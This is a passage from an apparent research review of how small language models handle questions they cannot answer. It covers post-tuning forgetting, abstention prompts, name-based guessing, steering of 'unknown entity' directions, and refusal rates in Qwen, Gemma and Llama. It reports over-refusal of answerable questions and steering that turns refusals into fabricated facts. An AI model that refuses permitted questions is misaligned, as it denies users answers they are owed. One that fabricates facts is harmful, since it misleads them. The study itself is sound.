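Suppose tuning lowers the chance that a single sample contains the correct answer from 20% to 2%. The chance of seeing the answer at least once in ten samples then falls from 89% to 18%, so the tuned model would usually seem to have lost the fact. With 64 samples, the chance would still be about 73%.

The heading of the published scores labels the tuned model's ceiling as a chat-prompt result, but the accompanying text treats it as a completion-prompt result. If the heading is right, the base and tuned models' ceilings come from different prompts as well as different weights.

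Another possible explanation, besides forgetting, is that tuning narrows the range of answers a model samples, which does happen in small models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3 7B, whose developers published the base model and a version from each stage of post-training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the final instruct model kept only 34% of the base model's diversity.

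The model kept its ability even though its sampling narrowed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model answered correctly in 56% of attempts and the final reasoning version in 93%, but every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. The same may not be true of factual recall, because a model can work out a sum but must have stored the area of an obscure lake to give it reliably.

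In Gemma 3 12B, tuning lowered both the chance that a single answer is right and the chance that any of several is. Narrowing does not explain this result either. If tuning had only concentrated the model's samples on the most common answer, that answer would still have won the vote and voted accuracy would not have changed. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) describes a different pattern, in which fine-tuning for reasoning usually raises the first chance and lowers the second. Tuning must have moved probability in Gemma 3 12B from correct areas to wrong ones or to replies without an area.

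Experiments on smaller models suggest how answers can shift in this way. For *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024), Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues tuned several base models themselves, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5. They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. For every token in a tuned model's reply, they checked how highly the base model ranked it in the same position.

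Models tuned with LoRA differed from their base models mostly in the first few tokens of each sentence, and the rest was usually what the base model would have written. Full fine-tuning changed tokens throughout. LoRA with 1,000 examples also produced more factual replies than full fine-tuning with 326,000.

Ghosh and colleagues traced some false statements to similar examples in the tuning data, from which the model had copied words. About 81% of the words that began with a strongly shifted token occurred somewhere in that data. This figure is weak evidence by itself, since common words would occur there anyway. They also found replies that began correctly but went on to include made-up claims, apparently because the tuning data had trained the model to write long replies.

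These experiments explain how a tuned model can come to prefer a wrong answer, but the model may still store the correct one. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the correct answer was perfectly identifiable from a model's internal state, yet the model was very unlikely to produce it even once in repeated samples. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that post-training does not change where facts are stored, though this does not guarantee that the facts themselves survive.

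Much larger models often fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to such failures. The share is lower in smaller models, which have not stored as many of the facts.

A retraining test could separate the two explanations. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) defines a fact as retained if some further change to the model restores the old performance. Its recovery test retrains the model on half of the old material and then asks it questions about the other half. The first half does not contain the answers to the second, so recovered performance on the second half shows that the facts had survived. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that a different prompt or brief retraining can restore abilities that seemed lost, and that accuracy at a single point does not show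 whether knowledge was erased or hidden.

One could retrain tuned Gemma 3 12B on half of the areas that its base version recalls and test it on the rest. Without such a test, the results show that tuning made correct areas much harder to obtain, but they don't establish that the model forgot them.

### What counts as unknown for each version

Whatever the cause, the tuned model's lower accuracy complicates any comparison of refusals on real names. Base Gemma 3 12B produced the correct area for 84 of the 100 places and the tuned version for 47, so the tuned model missed at least 37 places that the base model got right. If researchers used the base model's results to decide which places count as known, they would record the tuned model's refusals on those 37 as over-refusals and its invented areas as fabrications about familiar places, although the tuned model never produced a correct answer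 for any of them.

Researchers therefore need to establish what is unknown separately for each version, using repeated sampling like Gekhman and colleagues'. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) counts a medical or genetic term as latently known to the tuned model Llama 3.1 8B if at least one of 50 samples gives the term's correct identifier. It also separates terms the model gets right in more than a tenth of samples from those it gets right less often.

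Running the same test on the base model would give a second list of questions, those the base model can't answer. Questions that neither version can answer would show how tuning changes the response when the model lacks the answer. Questions that only the base model can answer would show what happens when tuning itself makes an answer inaccessible. Questions about invented names don't need to be sorted this way, because neither version could have learned about them.

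### A base model that leaves answers blank

Khalil and Mourad's system shows that a base model can abstain if the prompt gives it that option, even though it has never been trained to be a careful assistant. The final system used Gemma 3 27B, which is again well above the size range of small models.

For questions that might have no answer, the prompt lists 12 completed examples and ends with an unfinished line of the same form, such as "City where X died (or none if alive as of 1 July 2026):". About a third of the examples end in "none", so the model can abstain by continuing the pattern, without instructions or a chat template.

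The system then samples 128 or 256 continuations and keeps only answers that recur often enough. A city of death, for example, has to appear in at least 40% of the samples. If no city does, the system returns an empty answer, even if the model wrote "none" in few of them. Khalil and Mourad used training questions with known answers to set the threshold for each type of fact. The system also asks the model 16 times whether the person is alive or dead, and leaves the city blank if all 16 answers are "alive".

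Leaving an answer blank was correct for nearly a fifth of the competition's questions, because the person was alive, the company was not listed on an exchange or the country had no land border. The system's blanks had a precision of 0.722, meaning that 72.2% of the questions it left blank really had no answer. The recall was 0.892, so it left blank 89.2% of the questions that should have been blank. The usual combination of the two is

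F1 = 2 × 0.722 × 0.892 / (0.722 + 0.892) = 0.798.

If about 95 of the 475 test questions had no answer, the system correctly left about 85 of them blank and wrongly left blank about 33 questions that had an answer. With only the examples and the threshold, the system scored an F1 of 0.773, so most of the abstention did not depend on the check for living people.

The scoring rule favoured this design because a correct blank earned full marks and a guess in its place earned nothing. The software around the model applies the threshold, so a single reply from the same base model would show less caution. In these prompts, "none" means that a real person or company has no such attribute, not that the name is unknown. The same method would be easy to try on invented names, using the same prompt for a base model of 1 to 9 billion parameters and its tuned version.

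Without such prompting, a base model may be unable to express doubt in a way that reflects the gaps in its knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) examines a model trained only to predict Classical Chinese text. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a passage, was 2.39 times as high for fabricated historical events as for real ones. Yet it used more expressions of uncertainty on questions it could answer than on those it could not, because such expressions are a stylistic convention in classical texts.

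### Guesses from the form of a name

A repetition threshold works best when a model's guesses vary, but a name that suggests an answer leads the model to repeat the same guess. Khalil and Mourad found this when their model consistently named a city of death for someone still alive.

Work on much older models had already shown that they can guess answers from names. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, studied BERT, a model that fills gaps in sentences. Asked for the native language of French-speaking actors, it answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. In 12% of the questions in LAMA, a widely used test of factual knowledge, the answer was part of the name, as with the maker of the Apple Watch. When Poerner and colleagues removed these questions and those where a person's name gave the answer away, the smaller BERT model's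 accuracy fell from 29.2% to 20.2%.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, looked for the same habit in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Llama 2 7B and 13B. They put invented names into unfinished sentences about birthplaces, citizenship and five other types of fact, with at least five wordings for each. A prediction counted as confident if it was among the model's top three in at least five wordings. The models still made thousands of confident predictions about the invented names.

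Saynova and colleagues traced the predictions to different cues. Llama 2 7B predicted South Korean citizenship for the invented Ha Songmin, which fits the form of the name. It predicted Canadian citizenship for Wanda Hagel, as it also tended to do when the sentence contained only "she". It completed "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim", the first letters of the name. GPT-2 XL predicted Ukrainian citizenship for the invented Serok Nuvrome in six wordings.

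These fabrications show that agreement between samples or wordings does not prove knowledge. The same kind of guessing produces some correct answers about obscure real people, so a test that counts every correct answer as recall will overestimate what a model knows. Tuning could increase or reduce this guessing, but these experiments did not compare base models with their tuned versions.

### Echoes and less specific answers

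"Lim" is close to an echo, although it still makes a claim about a country. No study appears to have counted plain echoes in replies about unfamiliar names before and after tuning. The closest measurements come from *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Okulska, Naskręcki and colleagues, 2026), which tested six tuned models, five of them small. It counted a reply as an echo only if the reply began by copying at least 40% of the prompt word for word, a stricter definition than suits questions about Storyhouse.

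One set of prompts came from feeding each model's reply back to it as a new prompt for ten rounds. When the models always picked the most probable token, SmolLM2 1.7B echoed 12.5% of these prompts, Gemma 3n E4B 9.1%, Llama 3.2 3B 3.7% and Qwen3.5 4B 0.5%. Most of the prompts were assistant-style statements that contained no request, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models echo ordinary questions.

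The experiments on what causes echoing are more informative. Okulska and colleagues identified attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) that copy earlier tokens. Switching off the 16 strongest copying heads cut SmolLM2's echoes from 1.97% to 0.04% under random sampling, while switching off 16 random heads cut them only to 1.47%. Once a reply has begun to copy the prompt, these heads tend to continue the copying. Forcing the first five tokens of the prompt into the reply made Gemma 3n and Qwen3.5 echo the prompt in about 40% of samples, even for prompts they had not echoed on their own.

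*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares base and tuned versions and finds that instruction tuning changes how models process repeated items. But it does not count echoed replies, so it does not show whether tuning makes them more common.

The evidence on vague answers also comes only from base models. Srinivas and colleagues compared the probabilities that Pythia base models assigned to ready-made answers. The smaller models favored general phrases such as "his hometown", while the larger ones favored specific places. The smaller models favored general phrases after both real and invented names, which suggests a preference for common words more than caution about unfamiliar people. The larger models' preference for specific answers grew as the prompt gave more context about the person, even when the person was invented.

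## Gemma 2: a signal for unfamiliar names that chat training puts to use

Base models often complete a sentence about an invented person with a specific detail, but this output doesn't show whether they process invented and familiar names differently. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference inside the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. They found a signal for unfamiliar names in the base models and showed that it affects whether the chat versions refuse to answer.

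### Splitting activations into readable parts

While a model processes a text, it keeps a vector for each token, which is a long list of numbers called activations. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each property of the text over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite these vectors in a more readable form. It expands the vector x into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry, called a latent, has its own fixed direction, which is a vector of the same length as x. The autoencoder then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of these directions:

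x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here aᵢ is the activity of latent i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty for each active latent. The penalty makes the autoencoder describe each vector with only a few latents, and many latents respond to one recognisable thing. Training doesn't specify what a latent should respond to, so researchers find out by examining the texts that activate it.

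The equation also suggests a way to intervene. Adding a multiple of one direction to the activations has the same effect as turning up that latent:

x_new = x + α·d

This is a form of steering, and α sets its strength. Ferrando and colleagues used the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. Its developers trained the autoencoders on the base models' activations for ordinary pretraining text, so the latents describe Gemma 2 before chat training.

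### Finding the signal in the base model

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from the database Wikidata, along with facts about each. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the rest, which removes many cases where one lucky guess would have looked like knowledge. The unknown entities are obscure but real, unlike the invented names in HalluLens.

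They then measured how often each latent was active on the last token of the name, when the model has read the whole name. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is the share of unknown entities that activate it minus the share of known ones. For example, a hypothetical latent that activates on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. The score for known entities reverses the subtraction. In Gemma 2 2B, the highest scores rose until about layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

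A latent that separates known from unknown players might not do so for songs. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of entity. After excluding latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, they kept the top "known" latent and the top "unknown" latent for each model.

The two latents in Gemma 2 2B respond to small changes in a name. Michael Jordan, *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine" activate the known latent, while Michael Joordan, *20 Angry Men* and "Turquoise Submarine" activate the unknown one. The latents also respond to types of entity that were not used to select them, such as companies and monuments.

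Ferrando and colleagues ran a stricter test with 283 titles of songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how many titles activated each latent.

| Share of new songs (%) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activated the unknown latent | 53 | 55 | 76 |
| Activated the known latent | 6 | 22 | 13.4 |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but in both Gemma models the unknown latent missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of these misses may not be errors, because a new song can share its title with an older one. Still, a chat model that relied on this latent alone would miss many unfamiliar titles.

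The latents might respond only to how predictable a word is. For example, "Jordan" is more likely than "Joordan" to follow "Michael". To check, Ferrando and colleagues correlated each latent's activity on web text with the probability the model had given the current token. No correlation was above 0.067, which they call negligible. But the known latent in Gemma 2 2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and such a rare event cannot correlate strongly with something that varies across all tokens. If we treat the latent as either on or off, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens activating it are about 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, so predictability could be part of what it detects.

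This explanation is weaker for the unknown latents, because it predicts negative correlations and theirs were zero or slightly positive. Ferrando and colleagues do report that the tokens activating these latents tend to be somewhat less predictable, but they consider the effect modest.

### Pushing the signal in the chat model

The next experiments used the chat versions, which Google had trained to refuse some questions. Ferrando and colleagues put 100 questions about unknown entities of each type to Gemma 2 2B and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They then repeated the questions while adding a steering vector to the activations at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The steering strength α was between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the original activations.

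Without steering, the chat model refused some questions of every type. Steering along the unknown direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types, while steering along the known direction lowered it only slightly. As a control, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents at the same layers and strengths, because steering this strongly might change the replies whatever the direction.

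They also removed the unknown direction from the model. For every weight matrix W whose output is added to the activations, they subtracted the part that points along the direction d:

W_new = W − W·dᵀd

After this change, no layer can write along d, and refusals fell sharply. The pushes required activations far larger than usual, so this result is better evidence that the chat model normally uses d. However, the change applies to every token, so it could also disrupt other processes that use d.

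When asked for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, the unsteered chat model replied that it had no access to real-time information. When Ferrando and colleagues steered the model along the known direction, it replied that he was a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. The unsteered model correctly named Akron, Ohio, as LeBron James's birthplace, but it refused to answer when steered along the unknown direction.

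The main evidence from Gemma on known entities is this kind of example, but Ferrando and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B 100 questions about known entities. Llama already refused so many questions about unknown entities that pushing could add few refusals. Pushing the unknown direction increased refusals, and removing it from the weights reduced them. Pushing the known direction did not reduce refusals. Gemma 2 9B behaved like the 2B model, with smaller effects.

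Steering with the unknown direction reliably produces refusals, but steering with the known direction only sometimes turns a refusal into a fabrication. This may be because several signals can lead to a refusal, and steering with the known direction does not switch off all of them.

The strength of the push also matters, as seen in the replies to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, one of the basketball players unknown to Gemma 2 2B.

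| Strength α | Reply of the chat model |
|---|---|
| 0 | He was born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | He was born in Germany |
| 200 and 300 | It has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | It could not find a player of that name |
| 500 | He is a professional soccer player |
| 600 | It cannot give details of his birthplace |
| 700 | It asks for the correct spelling |
| 800 to 1,000 | "Leo Barnhart" is a professional soccer player |

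At a strength of 100, the reply became less specific before it turned into a refusal. At 500, within the range used for the main tests, the model fabricated a different sport for him. Increasing the strength therefore does not always make the model more cautious, even where the overall refusal rate is close to 100%.

### How the signal affects recall

The signal also influences how the model retrieves facts. When Gemma 2 completes a sentence about a basketball player, attention heads in early layers gather the parts of the name at its last token. Heads in later layers then move facts from that token to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. In Gemma 2 2B, two of the later heads retrieved words such as "Clippers", "Raptors" and "NBA" for Kawhi Leonard, and "reggae" and "Jamaican" for the song "Boombastic".

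Ferrando and colleagues located these heads with activation patching. They ran the model on a sentence about a known entity and saved its activations. They then ran it on the same sentence with an unknown entity, replaced one activation at a time with the saved one, and measured how far the prediction moved toward the answer for the known entity. If replacing one head's output moves the prediction much of the way, that head carries information the answer needs.

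The fact-fetching heads paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Pushing the unknown direction reduced this attention even for known names, and pushing the known direction increased it for unknown names. These tests used weaker pushes (α = 100 for Gemma and 20 for Llama) than the refusal experiments.

Ferrando and colleagues compared each direction with ten random latents on 100 prompts to check whether a push in any direction would have had the same effect. The table shows how many of the ten differences were statistically significant and had the expected sign.

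| Model | Known direction raises attention | Unknown direction lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown direction in Gemma 2 9B. That model's second-best unknown latent did pass 9 of 10 comparisons, so the signal may be spread over several latents, and studying only the best one can miss part of it.

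These results suggest why a base model would have such a signal before anyone trains it to refuse. The model has no facts to recall about an unfamiliar name, so attending to the name does little to help it predict the next word. But it still has to predict something, so it falls back on the kind of guesses that Saynova and colleagues traced to the form of a name.

The signal influences Gemma 2 2B's answer when the model is asked directly whether it knows an entity, but not enough to make the answer accurate. Ferrando and colleagues asked it "Are you sure you know the movie …? Answer yes or no.", with similar wordings for other types of entity, and it favoured "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering the model along the unknown direction weakened this preference for known entities, and steering it along the known direction slightly strengthened the preference for unknown ones.

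### What chat training added

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training gave an existing mechanism a new use. They found that directions identified with autoencoders trained on the base model also control refusals in the chat model. If chat training had built a separate detector for unfamiliar names, there would be little reason to expect the base model's directions to work so well.

Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions training data that encourages refusals in order to reduce hallucinations. If that data pairs questions about names the model cannot recall with refusals, and the other questions with answers, the model has to tell the two kinds of question apart. It already has a direction that separates them, so training could have just connected that direction to the words of a refusal. This would require a smaller change to the weights than learning which names are unfamiliar.

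The steering experiments show that the direction influences the tuned model, but they don't identify which training data linked it to refusal. Google applied several stages of post-training, and any of them could have contributed. The experiments also don't rule out a weaker link before post-training. Base models can refuse harmful requests presented in a chat format, but Ferrando and colleagues did not steer the base model along the unknown direction while asking it questions in that format. Running that test on the base model and on a version from each training stage would show when the direction begins to produce refusals.

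A chat model can also give a wrong answer despite some internal signal that it is wrong. Ferrando and colleagues studied the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, leaving out all questions that it refused. They looked for latents whose activity just before the answer differed between correct and wrong answers. The best one had an AUROC of 73.2%, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one correct answer correctly about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same latent responds to phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

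Its refusals did not always depend on the particular name either. Ferrando and colleagues left basketball players out of this experiment because the model refused almost every question about them. Chat training can evidently teach a model to refuse a whole type of question, which requires no signal for unfamiliar names.

### A default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, so the results may not apply to small models.

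Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the model the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat layout, and it continued with pickleball. When they used the chat layout to ask the same model, with the same weights, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

To find out why, they replaced parts of the model with 30 million features that resemble sparse autoencoder latents, then traced which features contributed to the first word of the reply. One group, which they label "can't answer", becomes active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks the information to reply. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group directly, so refusal is the default in the chat layout, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default.

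A familiar name switches the default off. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features related to him activated features for known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features in the original model. When they turned up the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned these features down for Michael Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

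This mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, it responded that it could not confidently name one. Some of the known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and turning them down far enough made the model refuse. The familiar name seems to have activated these features even though the model could not recall a paper Karpathy had written.

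Tests that use only invented names cannot detect this kind of fabrication. It may explain some of the invented achievements that Brzezinka found in answers about famous athletes, but nobody has traced the features of those Polish models.

Turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Michael Jordan, whereas in Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown direction produced refusals even for LeBron James. The changes that did work had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues think they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

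The default may also vary between models. Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as Leo Barnhorst's birthplace, which a strong default of refusing should have prevented. Kazei found that Qwen3-1.7B instead answers by default.

### Ignorance, ambiguity and safety

If chat training connects a signal for unfamiliar names to refusal, it might use the same mechanism that produces safety refusals. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction shared by refusals, whether the model lacks the knowledge, the question is ambiguous, or the request is harmful. They mainly studied the tuned model Qwen3-4B and ran further tests on Llama 3.2 3B.

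For missing knowledge, they replaced the named entity in real questions with a fictional one. For example, "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" became "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" They made similar pairs for the other two causes by removing a detail that made a question clear or by replacing a harmful action with a harmless one. For each cause, they averaged the activations at the last token over 64 questions that call for a refusal and subtracted the average for their 64 counterparts. The result, scaled to length 1, is the abstention direction for that cause.

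They steered the model with each direction while it answered 128 further pairs. Adding the missing-knowledge direction in the middle layers made the model refuse more questions about fictional names, but also more about real ones, while subtracting it led to fewer refusals. When asked when the Eco Tough-Guys, a fictional baseball team, last had a no-hitter, the unsteered model replied that the team was not recognised. With the direction subtracted, it gave the date June 15th, 2023. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect.

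Directions computed from matched pairs of questions, which differ only in the name, had consistently stronger effects than directions computed from separate collections of fictional and real questions, probably because the separate collections also differ in style and topic. But some fictional names in the matched pairs, such as Starlight Reverie and Eco Tough-Guys, sound made up, so the direction could partly represent fictional-sounding names rather than names the model cannot recall. The test questions came from the same source and share this problem.

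Itai and colleagues compared the three directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They took each direction from the layer where it worked best, and these layers were up to three apart.

| Pair of causes | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and safety | 0.190 |
| Missing knowledge and ambiguity | 0.163 |
| Ambiguity and safety | 0.092 |

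These values are small but well above chance, because a random direction typically has a cosine within about 0.02 of zero in this model. Even at the highest value, one direction accounts for only about 4% of the other's squared length (0.19² ≈ 0.036). The three kinds of refusal therefore share a component, but in Qwen3-4B most of each direction is separate.

The shared component was large enough to affect replies. Subtracting the ambiguity direction reduced refusals on fictional names but barely changed safety refusals. Steering with the missing-knowledge or safety direction affected both other kinds of refusal. In one case, Itai and colleagues asked who plays Susie Trenton, an invented character, in the film *When We First Met*. Without steering, the model did not recognise the character, but when they subtracted the safety direction, it named an actress who does not exist.

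A second study found much more overlap. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the directions for missing knowledge and for safety in the tuned models Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The cosine similarities were 0.794, 0.789 and 0.711 respectively, each taken at the layer where it was highest.

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Son and colleagues matched the two kinds of refusal by topic. For example, a model might have to refuse one request for a phone number because the person is fictional and another because the number is private. Itai and colleagues instead compared questions about novels and sports teams with requests for harmful instructions. When a sensitive request contains an unfamiliar name, a model may refuse for both reasons, as Gemma 2 may have done with the invented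 medicines in HalluLens.

Son and colleagues also trained probes to tell refused requests from answerable ones. A probe trained on safety questions classified 80% to 86% of knowledge questions correctly. A probe trained on knowledge questions classified only 58% to 63% of safety questions correctly, where guessing would score 50%. Safety refusals thus seem to contain most of what the two kinds of refusal share, while knowledge refusals also depend on something specific to them.

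Further fine-tuning on both kinds of refusal slightly lowered the cosine in all three models, for example from 0.794 to 0.745 in Llama 3 8B, so it did not merge them. Neither study examined base models, so the overlap could have existed before post-training or resulted from it. In either case, the example of the invented actress suggests that developers who weaken the shared component to reduce safety refusals may also make the model fabricate more answers about names it does not know.

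## Three small chat models with three refusal habits

A chat model can carry a signal for unfamiliar names and still rarely refuse, so we cannot predict a model's behavior from the signal alone. Kazei put the same 784 questions to tuned versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each answered 30% to 32% correctly, but their refusal rates differed far more. Llama refused 97.5% of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly, Gemma 55.2% and Qwen 37.4%.

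### Separating recent dates from missing facts

Tests of what a model knows often mix easy questions about the past with questions about events after its training data ends. In these tests, recent dates and wrong answers nearly always occur together, so a model that refused every question containing "2025" would seem to detect the limits of its knowledge when it was only responding to the date.

Kazei's question set, ConfabQA, breaks this link by adding obscure older facts. It has 143 questions about well-known older facts, 153 about obscure ones and 488 about events he classed as later than the models' training data. Each group covers science, history, culture and cinema. Many questions come from templates, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in a given year. The older answers were probably in the training data, so a model that misses one has failed to learn or recall it.

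A fifth subject, sports, was too hard to be useful. In a trial run, Qwen answered none of 26 sports questions correctly, including ten that Kazei had classed as well known. One of its answers was that the Los Angeles Dodgers beat the Chicago Cubs in the 2023 World Series, which the Texas Rangers won.

Each model answered every question once, always picking the most probable token, and Kazei switched off Qwen's optional written reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B labeled all three models' answers, including its own, and no second judge has checked its labels for Llama's answers. Kazei cut every answer off after 64 tokens, so an answer that disclaimed all knowledge would count as a refusal even if the model would have started fabricating after the cutoff.

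### Equal accuracy, unequal refusals

The table shows how the three models performed.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions (%) | 30.0 | 31.9 | 30.6 |
| Correct, older facts (%) | 47.3 | 69.6 | 80.7 |
| Correct, later events (%) | 19.5 | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| Later events: refusals among questions not answered correctly | 147 of 393 | 245 of 444 | 475 of 487 |

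The totals are close because Llama's lead on older facts offsets its losses on later events. Llama answered one of the 488 later questions correctly, while Qwen answered 95. Part of this gap comes from the dates of the training data. Llama's training data ends in December 2023, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, a description of the model for developers. ConfabQA uses a cutoff of September 2024, and 107 of the later questions concern events with listed dates before that cutoff. Qwen also seems to have learned about some of the later events. It did better on later science questions (42.0%) than on older ones (28.7%), which Kazei attributes to a few questions about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX.

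The models differed most in how often they were wrong. Qwen gave 402 wrong answers, while Kazei's published figures imply that Llama gave only 44. The two models would score the same on a benchmark that counted only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring pushes developers toward models that guess.

Kazei also tested Qwen and Llama on samples from two existing question sets. PopQA consists of short questions made from database entries about people, places and works, and TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions. Llama refused 62.9% of the PopQA questions and 31.5% of the TriviaQA questions, while Qwen refused 1.7% and 1.2%. The next table compares the two models only on questions they refused or answered wrongly. Several of these percentages are calculated from Kazei's counts and do not appear in his paper.

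| Share of failed questions that the model refused (%) | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| ConfabQA, later events | 37 | 98 |
| ConfabQA, older facts | 0 | 44 |
| PopQA | 2 | 72 |
| TriviaQA | 2 | 58 |

Llama therefore refuses many questions about undated or older facts, while Qwen refuses almost none. Llama also seems to refuse mostly questions it would have gotten wrong. On PopQA, it attempted 297 of 800 questions and got 102 right, or 34%, while Qwen attempted nearly all of them and got about 16% right. But Kazei did not make Llama answer the questions it had refused, a step Pan and colleagues take for their Refusal Index, so the number of over-refusals is unknown. It could be large, since the related Llama 3.1 8B refused most short questions about real subjects in HalluLens.

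### A recent date as the trigger

All 147 of Qwen's refusals in ConfabQA were replies to questions about later events. If Qwen had refused as often when it failed on older facts (102 obscure questions and 54 well-known ones) as when it failed on later events, it would have refused about 58 more questions.

When asked who was the 27th US president, from 1909 to 1913, Qwen named Theodore Roosevelt instead of William Howard Taft. It also named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt as the West German chancellor from 1969 to 1974. The tokens in each answer had an average probability of about 95%, so neither the text nor the probabilities marked the answer as a guess. Both questions mention years, so a date alone does not trigger a refusal, and apparently the date has to be recent.

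Qwen's refusals usually open with a training cutoff, but the year varies. It gave 2023 when asked about the film *Mickey 17* and 2024 when asked about a Taylor Swift album released in April 2024. The cutoff looks more like a stock phrase than accurate information about its training.

A recent date did not always make Qwen refuse, since it also gave 246 wrong answers about later events. Kazei tested whether the wording of the question explained the difference. A classifier that saw only the words correctly predicted whether Qwen would refuse or answer wrongly in 77.4% of these cases, compared with 62.6% for always predicting a wrong answer. A probe that read the model's internal state just before the reply was right in 87.0%. The state thus contains information about the coming refusal that the classifier could not find in the words, but Kazei did not identify it. Both scores may have been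 raised by near-duplicate questions in ConfabQA, which could appear in both the training and test data.

Dates are probably not the only trigger for refusals in the Qwen3 family. In experiments by Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B refused a question about the fictional Eco Tough-Guys even though the question mentioned no recent date. ConfabQA has no invented names, so it does not test whether Qwen3-1.7B would also refuse questions about them.

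Gemma refused more than half of the later questions it failed, but only a handful of questions in PopQA and TriviaQA. On this evidence, it resembles Qwen more than Llama. Yet it refused some of Ferrando and colleagues' questions about obscure entities of every type. They worded their questions differently and detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and either could explain the discrepancy.

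Llama's prompt may partly explain its 97.5%. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, rstaruch noticed that the Llama 3.2 chat template adds two lines to every conversation. One gives December 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge, and the other gives today's date, 26 July 2024 in the example. Someone from Meta's Llama team replied that this was intended. Meta's prompt guide for Llama 3.1 shows the same two lines.

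If Kazei used the default template, every prompt included Llama's knowledge cutoff. With the date in that example, a question about 2025 would be about the future, and a refusal would be the only sensible reply. His paper does not discuss the template. Asking the later questions again without the two lines would show how much those lines contribute to the refusals. The lines are less likely to explain the refusals on PopQA, where most questions have nothing to do with recent events.

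### Pushing Qwen toward and away from refusal

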